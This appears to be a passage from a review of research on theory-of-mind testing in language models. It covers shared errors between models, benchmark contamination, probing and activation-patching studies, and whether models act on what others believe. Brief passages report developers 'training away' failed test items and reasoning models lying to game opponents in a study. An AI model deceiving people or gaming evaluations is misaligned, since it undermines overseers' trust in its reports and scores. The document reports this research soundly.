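A study of many models will also contain some tied scores, whatever the models are like. The 192 passages that Trott and colleagues used allow only 48 different scores between 50% and 74.5%. If all 41 of their models had scored in that range, exact ties would have been almost certain. It would therefore be a mistake to pick out a matching pair afterwards and look for its cause.

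When each item is scored right or wrong, a model's average determines its spread across items. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion correct, so it is 0.4 for any model that gets 80% right. If two models have the same average, a matching spread across items is therefore no further evidence that they are similar. A matching spread is informative only if it is measured across something else, such as different stories or repeated runs.

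### Tests that can't tell models apart

Many of the closest matches are ceiling effects, which occur when a test is too easy to separate the models. For example, the five models that de Haan and colleagues tested all had near-perfect Sally-Anne scores. Harder items can show whether such models are equally able. GPT-4 and R1 tied on StorySim's Sally-Anne story but were 12 points apart on its random stories.

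Scores also cluster near chance, where models that behave in opposite ways can tie. On a balanced test with two locations, a model that always names the old location and one that always names the new location both score 50%. Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B and 13B scored above chance on false-belief passages with "thinks" but well below chance on those without it. An average over the two kinds of passage shows neither result.

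Mixing easy and hard items has a similar effect. Shapira and colleagues turned 30 ToMi stories into 180 unfinished sentences. A third of them were about plain facts, and these were easy for both models below.

| Sentences about | Number | GPT-3-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object is now | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Where it was at the start | 30 | 97% | 90% |
| What one character believes | 60 | 62% | 73% |
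| What one character thinks another believes | 60 | 25% | 40% |
| *All* | 180 | 62% | 69% |

The two models differ by 8 points overall, but by 13 on the 120 sentences about beliefs. If the test had included more questions about facts, their overall scores would have been almost equal. Scoring each kind of question separately is enough to reveal this problem.

### Comparing answers item by item

Two models can each get 80 out of 100 two-choice items right and still differ in how often they give the same answer. They agree on only 60 items if they miss entirely different ones, and on all 100 if they miss the same 20. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 items, because both are right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2).

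Chance-corrected agreement takes out the agreement one would expect from independent errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a version called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as two models with independent errors would, and 1 means they agree on everything. If the two models above agree on 92% of the items, k is (0.92 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.75. They share 16 of their 20 errors, instead of the 4 expected by chance.

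This measure becomes unstable when scores are close to 100%. Two models that each miss 5 out of 100 items should agree on 90.5% of them by chance. If they share one error, k is about 0.16, and if they share two, it is about 0.37, so one more shared error more than doubles k. A test that is too easy to separate the models' average scores is therefore also a poor test of whether they make the same mistakes.

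Even a high k may reflect only the difficulty of the items. On a 100-item test, two models might both always solve 72 items, both always miss 12 and guess independently on the other 16. Each model would average 80%, they would agree on 92% of the items, and k would be 0.75. The 12 shared failures might come from a common habit, faulty official answers or confusing stories. Giving the same items to people helps to separate these explanations. If people also miss the 12 items, the items are probably at fault, but if people solve them easily, the models are more likely to have something in common.

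Tests with more than two options give more information because two models can choose different wrong answers, but error consistency counts these as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA, which uses the probability that both models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. However, CAPA detects similarity only if the models' confidence varies from item to item, so two copies of one model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on two-choice items would get a CAPA of 0.

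### What item-level results show about theory of mind

The most detailed evidence on theory of mind comes from Trott and colleagues. They correlated the log odds across the 192 passages for all 820 pairs of their 41 models, then drew a map on which models with highly correlated log odds lie close together. Models from the same family clustered clearly. One dimension of the map roughly followed accuracy, and the more accurate models resembled one another.

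Most of the families included both base and instruction-tuned versions. A tuned model evidently resembled the rest of its own family more than it resembled other makers' tuned models, which suggests that pretraining data and methods still affect how a model answers these stories after tuning.

However, two models can have correlated log odds and still give different answers. Adding 2 to all of a model's log odds would change many of its answers but not its correlations with other models. Two models also become more correlated as they get better at the task, because both then favour the start location when the character missed the move and the end location when he saw it. A stricter analysis would remove the effect of what the character knows and then check whether the remaining variation is correlated. If it were, the models would share something other than the right answers, such as the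 habit of expecting a false belief after "thinks".

The models resembled people only modestly on individual passages. The best match was an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 13B, whose log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. The true match may be closer, because the human figures for single passages are rough. Still, a model whose average is only 8 points below people's can differ from them considerably on particular passages.

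StorySim also shows that models can get similar scores while making different errors. GPT-4 and R1 nearly tied on first-order questions when few events separated Alice's two moves, but GPT-4 usually erred by refusing to answer and R1 by running out of space.

### Shared errors on other kinds of test

Most research on shared errors uses questions about general knowledge and reasoning. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards and a set of ratings of job applicants. (This is not the Kim whose team built FANToM.) For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

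| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Coming from the same company explains only a small part of the similarity between models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, even when they came from different companies and had different basic designs. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic design added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

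Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or about 3,100, and chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of those (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but agreement this close strongly suggests a common origin.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for this pattern.

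Model family also made a fairly small difference to how often errors were shared in a study of 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured errors with a simple classifier that reads each model's internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two models were each wrong 20% of the time, those correlations would mean about 10 and 8 shared errors per 100 items, compared with 4 if the errors were independent.

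A tempting wrong answer can make otherwise different models agree. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. When every model chooses the same wrong answer, the official answer may be wrong.

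These figures may not apply to theory of mind. The method of Kim and colleagues can't be used on a false-belief story with two locations, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. It would work on StorySim, which has six locations. Two models that each picked a wrong location at random would agree only about one time in five.

### Shared text, copied answers and similar tuning

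If models resemble one another because they learned from the same web text, base models from different makers should give similar answers before any further training. Their answers should also change in the same way when a story describes something unusual, for example if Anne leaves her fork in the bedroom. Trott's clusters fit this explanation, but models in one family share a design and a training method as well as data, and the map can't show which of these makes them similar.

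Developers also train models on text written by other models, which is called distillation. A distilled model should share unusual errors with its "teacher" that it doesn't share with other equally accurate models. The Qwen model that scored like R1 in the StorySim experiment was a distilled version of R1. However, GPT-4 and Llama 4 Maverick scored almost the same as those two, so distillation isn't needed to explain the match. R1 did better than its distilled version on second-order questions.

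Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer partly to avoid this problem. That doesn't remove it completely, because a developer can also train on a competitor's outputs, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it has.

Similar post-training may also make models alike. If so, tuned models from different makers should agree more than their base versions do. Goel and colleagues found some support for this, since the link between capability and shared mistakes was stronger among instruction-tuned models. On theory-of-mind tests, tuned models might be cautious in the same way, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were on the faux pas test.

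### Checking for contamination

If several models have trained on the same published test, they may all score high on it and give the same answers. A telling sign of this would be a model giving the official answer even where that answer is wrong and most people disagree with it.

The usual way to check whether models have seen test questions in training is to compare their scores on published and new questions. Shapira and colleagues did this with SocialIQa, which has a published set of questions and a secret one. They drew 11 samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference between the sets for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They rightly call this inconclusive. Even with 1,100 different questions from each set, the margin of error on the difference between GPT-4's two scores would be about 3 points, and a model can learn from similar questions without having seen the exact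 ones.

They also noticed that the best scores tended to be higher on older datasets. Models have had more chances to train on older datasets, but researchers have also been writing harder tests as models improve, so either could explain the trend.

Having seen a test doesn't guarantee a high score either. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test items from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. In one part of BIG-bench, the model has to work out what follows from sentences such as "John knows that Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen". GPT-4 scored 43% on this part, when always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. It isn't clear whether GPT-4 had seen items from this part, but if it had, the exposure didn't help much.

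Some researchers check whether a model saw test material in training by prompting it directly. *XToM* (2025), a theory-of-mind test in several languages, and *MuSeToM* (2026), a test about beliefs based on different senses, both ask the model to produce an example from a named benchmark. Both also give it the first sentence of a story and ask it to reproduce the next. An exact reproduction is good evidence that the model saw the text, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model can learn from a story without being able to recite it. *MuSeToM* found no sign of direct contamination in the older stories it builds on, but says it can't rule contamination out.

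If the training data is public, researchers can search it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) searched OLMo 2's pretraining data for 13-word sequences from two language-understanding benchmarks. The data contained much of the source material for one benchmark, but the benchmark's own entries appeared only rarely. A search that doesn't distinguish source material from benchmark entries could therefore greatly overstate contamination.

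A search for exact wording can also understate contamination. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which training on altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data. It also reports that larger models are more sensitive to contamination, which may explain some of their advantage on published tests. The plot of the Sally-Anne test is so widely known that a model may recognise it even when the names and objects change. De Haan and colleagues are cautious about their own near-perfect results for this reason, since all their versions of the test have the same structure.

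Getachew and Saparov's generated stories are so long and random that a model is very unlikely to have trained on an exact copy. The researchers searched C4, a large collection of web text, for five-word sequences from the stories and found none, though C4 is only part of what most models train on. A model may still have trained on other stories of the same type. GPT-4 and R1 scored lower on the random stories, which may show how much familiarity with the Sally-Anne plot helps, but the random stories may also just be harder.

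A test can also lose its value after publication. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe "training away", in which a developer updates a model on the items it failed. The model's score rises, although its way of solving such items may be no better. Writing new items helps only temporarily, because researchers have to send them to the developer's servers to test the model, and the developer may use them in the next update. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore recommend open models, which stay the same after release, but a new open model could still have been trained on every test published before it.

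### Evidence for a common ability

Similar scores might also mean that the models have acquired the same ability. If so, a model's score on one theory-of-mind test should predict its scores on other tasks that require the ability, and should predict them better than its general language skill does.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 open models from seven families on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 datasets on pragmatics, the understanding of what people mean beyond their literal words. The models' average scores on the two groups of datasets correlated at 0.68, so either one accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. The researchers also predicted pragmatics scores from model size, type of training and either a theory-of-mind score or a score for general language ability. The predictions were better with the theory-of-mind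 score.

This is some of the best evidence that theory-of-mind scores reflect more than a separate trick for each test, but it has other possible explanations. The analysis sorted models into only three size groups, and the smallest group ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest models in that group probably do better than the smallest on almost everything. The analysis also did not account for model family. The language tests covered grammar and whether one sentence follows from another, while most theory-of-mind and pragmatics items ask about a short story or situation, so general skill at reading stories could explain much of the link.

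A test with equally long stories that have no minds in them, such as StorySim's questions about moving objects, would help to separate these explanations. If theory-of-mind scores still predicted pragmatics scores among models that scored equally on that test, a shared skill in reading stories would not be enough to explain the link.

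## What happens inside a model that solves a false-belief task?

When Qwen2.5-14B answers a simple false-belief question, it relies partly on components it also uses for questions about outdated photographs and copied variables in computer code. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) reported this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. Their result makes it unlikely that the model just recites memorised Sally-Anne stories, and counts against a mechanism that deals only with minds. But their experiments examined how the model finally chooses between two answers, not how it works out what a character has seen.

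A model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token of a text, and several dozen layers update these lists one after another. Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model has gathered what it needs for the answer by the end of the question. In any open-weight model, researchers can record the activations or change them to see how this affects the answer.

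### Reading a belief from the activations

In probing, researchers record a model's activations while it processes many stories. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about each story from the activations alone, such as whether a character's belief is true.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was an early use of probes on this problem. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The story ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and the probes had to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it. In Mistral-7B, probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at what Noor would believe, but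 those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) makes the same point about its own probes. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tried steering, which means pushing activations in a chosen direction while the model answers. They pushed activations in the most informative heads towards the pattern for "Noor believes this, but it is false". The table shows accuracy before and after steering.

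| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

The heads clearly affect the answers. With steering, Mistral also got better at telling the two versions of a story apart (last column). DeepSeek barely improved at this, so steering mostly made it more likely to give the false-belief answer, much as the word "thinks" does in the experiments by Kouwenhoven and colleagues.

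A more powerful probe can extract more information, but it may do some of the reasoning itself. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, April 2026) used a whole language model as the probe. One copy of Llama-3-8B processed a negotiation over food, water and firewood. A second copy received its activations and had to identify how much each negotiator wanted each item. For one negotiator, the second copy was right 41% of the time with activations from layer 2, but only 2% with activations from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. But activations in the first few layers are still close to the text itself, so the second copy may have effectively received the negotiation's text and inferred the answer itself.

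They then trained small additions to the early layers to make the second copy answer correctly more often, which raised the figure for layer 24 from 2% to 51%. The model's replies in negotiations also improved. Human raters scored how well they took account of the other side's mental states, and the average rose from 0.165 to 0.485 out of 1. A version trained to write out those mental states before replying reached 0.36. The improvement is useful in practice, but the training used the correct answers, so it doesn't show that the original model already had this knowledge and failed to apply it.

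### Swapping activations between two stories

Activation patching is a more direct test of what causes an answer. Researchers run a model on two closely matched prompts, copy the activations of one component from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, that component can affect the answer to such prompts. The component may do something else in other stories, and the swap can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

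*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Llama-3-70B and two other models. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, and its correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned.

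The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second story into the model's run on the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activations contained the answer itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the first story, and tea is the first drink in the second. The activations at these layers evidently contained a pointer to "the first drink", which the model used a few layers later to retrieve the word.

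Other stories stated whether one character could watch the other. Swapping the activations of that sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to what the character would have seen. Each of these experiments used 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so they don't show why it sometimes fails.

### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues wanted to know whether the components that handle beliefs also handle things that have nothing to do with minds. They wrote matched prompts for three tasks:

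| Task | The representation is outdated | The representation is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck. |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it. | The photographer takes the picture afterwards. |
| Python code | *b* is a copy of the list *a*, and then *a* changes. | *b* is another name for *a*, and then *a* changes. |

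The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck, where the photograph shows it, or what one element of *b* is. The belief and photograph tasks also had two other versions, about dyed hair and a library book.

To find the heads that respond to whether a belief is outdated, the researchers paired stories with the same correct answer. Suppose Alice misses a move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one story and watches a move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the other. The correct answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head's output indicates that Alice's belief is up to date, copying that output from the second story into the first should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the wrong answer for both.

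In Qwen, the heads with the strongest effect of this kind were in layers 29 to 35 of 48. Sahin and colleagues call them divergence heads because they respond to a difference between a representation and the world. Other pairs of stories differed in the answer but not in whether the belief was outdated. For these pairs, the heads with the strongest effect were mostly different ones, in layers 36 to 46, which retrieve the answer. When stories differed in both the answer and whether the belief was outdated, the effect of each of Qwen's 1,920 heads was close to the sum of its two separate effects (the correlation was 0.98, and 0.99 in Gemma-2-27B).

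The pattern of effects for outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for outdated photographs and at 0.87 with the pattern for copied lists. In Gemma, the divergence heads for beliefs and photographs also overlapped, but the researchers didn't run the swaps on code in that model.

The same heads could carry different signals in different tasks, so similar patterns don't prove that they do the same job in each. To test this, the researchers measured how the activity of 22 divergence heads in Qwen differed between outdated and up-to-date prompts in one task, then added this difference to the heads' activity while the model worked on another task. The table shows how far this shifted the log odds of the two answers, as a percentage of the shift produced by the second task's own difference.

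| Task the model was working on | Difference from beliefs | Difference from photographs | Difference from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal taken from photographs shifted answers about Alice slightly more than one taken from beliefs did. When the researchers shuffled the differences among the 22 heads, the effect nearly vanished. Transfer to photographs and code was weaker, perhaps partly because the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on beliefs.

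We would not expect a model that had only memorised Sally-Anne stories to use the same heads for a Python list. The model tested could still be following a learned template, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge, but the template would have to be abstract enough to cover trucks, photographs and code. The use of the same heads across these tasks is also evidence against a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds, at least at this stage of the process.

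The divergence heads seem to work partly by directing where the retrieval heads attend. In false-belief stories, the retrieval heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the new one. When the researchers subtracted four times the typical difference between false-belief and true-belief stories, the new location received more attention than the old. The model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, because it had strongly favoured the correct answer before the change. Adding the difference to true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 93% to 64%. Undoing the change in what the retrieval heads were searching for reversed 21% of the shift in log odds after the subtraction and 58% after the addition, so the signal must also reach the answer by other routes.

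### What the shared heads leave open

All the swaps were at the last token of the prompt. By then, the model may already have worked out from "is unable to see the truck" that Alice doesn't know about the move. The photographs and the code require no such step, because the answers don't depend on what anyone notices. If Qwen has a component used only for reasoning about minds, it could act earlier in the text, as the visibility step did in Llama.

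Another problem is that the text in all three tasks mentions the outdated value first. Heads that only distinguished "use the earlier value" from "use the later value" would give much the same results, and Llama's pointer to "the first drink" shows that models do track order. Sahin and colleagues matched the exact position of the answer in a version of the code task, and the swaps had 89% to 99% of their usual effect, but the old value still came before the new one. A story that mentions Juniper Lane first, and then says where Alice had seen the truck that morning, would separate the two explanations.

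The study also tests only first-order beliefs, and only in two instruction-tuned models. It doesn't show whether the same heads matter for desires, intentions or the more varied plots that models often get wrong.

### Where a model separates belief from reality

In their July 2026 study, Steele and colleagues randomised the order of the sentences, so order can't explain their results. Their main items were very simple. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is really red. The model has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the cup itself. They ran the causal tests on Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

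They chose models of this size because smaller ones had failed the story in which Carol sees only one of two people paint a cup. But the boundary between 3 and 7 billion parameters depends partly on the prompt. After being shown four solved examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 87% of these stories right, whichever painter came last. Solved examples didn't help it distinguish Anna's belief from reality, and it learned to answer by the order of the sentences instead.

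The causal test used a search procedure to find a small part of the activations that would change the answer when swapped between items. The search found a part that stores the colour in the activations at the colour word. Swapping in this part from an item with a different colour changed the model's answer to that colour. A part found with questions about Anna's belief had about 90% as much control over answers to questions about reality, so the model seems to store the believed colour and the real colour in the same format.

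The separation between belief and reality appeared at the end of the question instead. The researchers replaced a small part of the activations at that point with the same part from an unrelated text, about someone's belief that a different object was a different colour. In every case, the model changed its answer from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, and never gave the colour from the other text. The copied part therefore works like a switch that selects whose version of the facts the model reports. A similar part selects reality, and neither part had much of the other's effect.

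A search like this can find a part that can change the answer but plays no role in ordinary use. To check for this, the researchers removed each switch while the model answered normally. OLMo's accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

The study also shows how probes can mislead. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the activations at the colour word perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones. But at that word, the part that controlled the answer worked the same way for both. Someone relying on the probe would have wrongly concluded that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word.

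For nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, the model seems to reuse the same storage. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the part that controlled answers about one person's belief had 90% as much control over nested beliefs, and transfer in the other direction was complete. But in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, nested beliefs had their own switch. Each result comes from a single model, and Steele and colleagues call them preliminary.

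*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper, reports much the same switch for paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A switch found with one kind of sentence had 71% to 89% as much control over the others, depending on the model. The models seem to process "Anna believes the cup is blue" much like "In the painting, the cup is blue", which fits the finding about photographs and code. So the "belief heads" that *Mechanist* (2026) describes in Pythia and OLMo models may not be specific to beliefs, even though they matter for answers about stated beliefs.

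Most of these items state the belief, so the model only has to report it. When the base models had to infer Carol's belief from what she saw, they stored the result mostly in the same place. Changing which painter Carol saw also changed the answer in about 99% of cases, so the model uses that information. But the researchers didn't locate the components that turn what Carol saw into what she believes. The swaps in Qwen also left out this step, which is the one that most resembles mentalising.

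### Do people use general mechanisms too?

If people too solve false-belief tasks with general mechanisms, finding such mechanisms in a model doesn't show that it lacks theory of mind. Everyone needs some general abilities for these tasks, such as language and working memory. Saxe and Baron-Cohen (2006) explain in *The neuroscience of theory of mind* that the dispute is over whether people also use a special mechanism.

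Much of the evidence comes from comparing false beliefs with "false" photographs. In brain scans, several regions are more active when people read about a false belief than when they read about an outdated photograph. *Taking common ground into account* found this difference on both sides of the brain in the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Some older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the belief task, which also suggests that beliefs require something extra. *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion* (Perner, Leekam and colleagues, 1998) found that three- and four-year-olds did equally well on both tasks on average, but that a child's result on one did little to predict their result on the other.

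Other findings point towards shared mechanisms. *Testing the domain-specificity of belief reasoning* describes 11 people with brain damage whose results on the false-belief and false-photograph tasks were very similar, and those who had a selective difficulty with false beliefs also had difficulty with photographs. The brain scans have another possible explanation. According to *False belief vs. false photographs* (Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta, 2011), the photograph stories put more strain on working memory, and activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls as that strain increases. Mitchell points out that a similar region is also active when people redirect their attention in tasks with no social content.

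The photograph may also be the wrong comparison. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, reviews the argument that an outdated photograph isn't false, because it correctly shows an earlier situation. A signpost that still points to the playground after the ice cream van has gone to the church is a better match, since it misrepresents where the van is now. Children's results on the signpost task correlate strongly with their false-belief results, even after accounting for age and the photograph task. Training on one of these tasks can improve results on the other, which isn't the case for photographs and beliefs. Autistic children do as badly on the signpost task as on the false-belief task. Leekam concludes that they have difficulty with false representations in general, not only with minds.

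The same objection applies to the experiments on Qwen, because a copied list is also a correct record of an earlier state. The shared heads may respond to whether information is old rather than whether it is false. Signpost stories and stories about a bag whose label was wrong from the start would help test this.

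## Do models that pass the tests act on what others believe?

Models that pass the tests often fail to act on what others believe. A model can correctly say that Sally will look in the basket and still fail to tell her that Anne has moved the marble, even when its task is to help Sally. In studies from 2024 to 2026, models answered nearly all questions about what a character knew but did much worse when they had to use that knowledge. Letting models reason before they act closes much of the gap, and in one study GPT-5 acted on beliefs about as well as it answered questions about them.

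### Predicting a move and countering it

Most theory-of-mind tests measure whether a model can predict what someone else thinks or does. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this ability, which it calls literal theory of mind, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the other person. Psychologists assume that people who can predict someone's behaviour will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume the same of language models, so a benchmark made up only of questions can be misleading.

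Their main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move 100 times in a row. If the opponent always plays rock, the best reply is always paper. They measure how well a model adapts by its regret per round:

regret = (reward for the best possible play − reward earned) / number of rounds

A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Always playing paper earns 1 point per round, so its regret is 0. Choosing evenly among the three moves earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1.

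Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves correctly, but its regret was 0.97, almost the same as for random play. If it had countered the moves it predicted, its regret would have been 0.05. Mixtral 8x7B also predicted nearly every move correctly, and its regret was lower, at 0.54. A simple program that counted past moves and learned which replies worked had a regret of 0.08.

The example shows that a model can fail to use its own predictions. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind, because a model can predict a constant move without considering what the opponent believes. Choosing the reply also requires other skills. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when the prompt gave the opponent's next move. It had nothing left to infer about the opponent, so the remaining errors must have come from working out the best reply. Its regret fell to 0.10 when the prompt also included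 an instruction to maximise its reward and left out the table of payoffs.

Reasoning training changed the results but did not make them consistent. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 correctly predicted just 64% of the constant opponent's moves when asked, yet its regret against that opponent was only 0.07, lower than acting on those predictions would have allowed. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to its moves.

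### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between questions about the same story. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, and whether she will pay for the can or report it. It is then told that Mary paid, and has to say whether that was reasonable. The table shows the percentage of right answers for six of the 21 models in the updated results. Guessing would give 50%.

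| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 50 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98 | 58 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 64 | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97 | 74 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 84 | 60 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the character is unaware of the problem in every story and a model that always answers "no" gets them all right. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 92% on whether the character is aware, more than the reasoning model o3-mini (85%), but only 22% on what the character would do. Adding stories in which Mary has seen the mould would show how much of the first-column scores comes from a tendency to answer "no".

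The low scores in the other columns are harder to explain away. GPT-4o's score of 15% means that it called buying the crisps unreasonable about 85% of the time, as if Mary knew what the reader knows. People answered the three questions more consistently.

The models could often use their own answer about what Mary knew when the prompt included it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting what she would do and from 25% to 84% on judging whether her behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, but still scored only 42% on judging her behaviour. A general instruction to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without establishing whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

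GPT-5 is the newest model in these results. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described a "knowing-doing gap", in which models do not consistently act on their predictions about others. But predicting what Mary will do is also a way of answering questions. Two experiments from 2026 instead required newer models to make their own choices.

### Ask, tell or pass

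In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) made the model a player in a text game, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. People put objects into containers, move them around and leave the room. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can ask someone what the container holds, tell someone, or pass. Asking or telling carries a half-point penalty.

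If B saw an apple go into the bag and left before D replaced the apple with a ball, the model should tell B about the ball. If B already has the right answer, the model should pass. When the model itself has to answer, it should pass if it was in the room at the end. If it left while others stayed, it should ask B, because someone may have changed the contents.

Ackerman tested 28 models, all released since May 2024, and ten people on 26 kinds of scenario. Each model saw every kind ten times. A player who always chose the same action would score 50% on each task. The people did well on all the tasks, but they came from AI alignment chat groups. Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the game is clear and playable.

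The table shows results for seven of the more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, when they had to respond without reasoning first. The first column covers only six of them, because one didn't keep to one-word answers. For the last column, the models received a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story.

| What the model had to track | Answering a question | Choosing an action | Choosing an action, with the list |
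|---|---|---|---|
| Whether B knows the contents | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| Whether B's belief is true or false | 100% | 64% | 97% |
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 62% | 53% | 92% |

The middle row shows the clearest gap between answering and acting, although the two scores aren't fully comparable. Ackerman asked what B believed only in false-belief scenarios, while the action score also covers scenarios in which B's belief was true and the model should have kept quiet. Without reasoning, models tended to tell B anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%, which is what a model would get if it always corrected false beliefs but also needlessly "corrected" true ones four times in five. GPT-5.2 scored 98%, so not all models have this problem when they answer without reasoning.

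The bottom row shows a different weakness. In the standard game, no model without reasoning did notably better than chance at judging whether its own information might be out of date. The scoring can explain some of the wrong actions. Asking B guarantees half a point after the penalty, while passing earns a full point if nobody has touched the container, so a player who thinks the contents are probably unchanged should pass. But the scoring can't explain the poor answers when models were simply asked whether they knew the contents for certain, which carried no penalty. The models seem to have assumed that the last thing they saw was still true, a mistake they seldom made when reasoning about B.

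Reasoning helped with all of this. The best reasoning models were nearly perfect on every task, and several matched people on self-knowledge. Reasoning models also lied to opponents more often, and more usefully. They gave up half a point to mislead an opponent who was about to answer correctly, and kept it when the opponent was already wrong. The latest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones, possibly because of how their developers trained their character.

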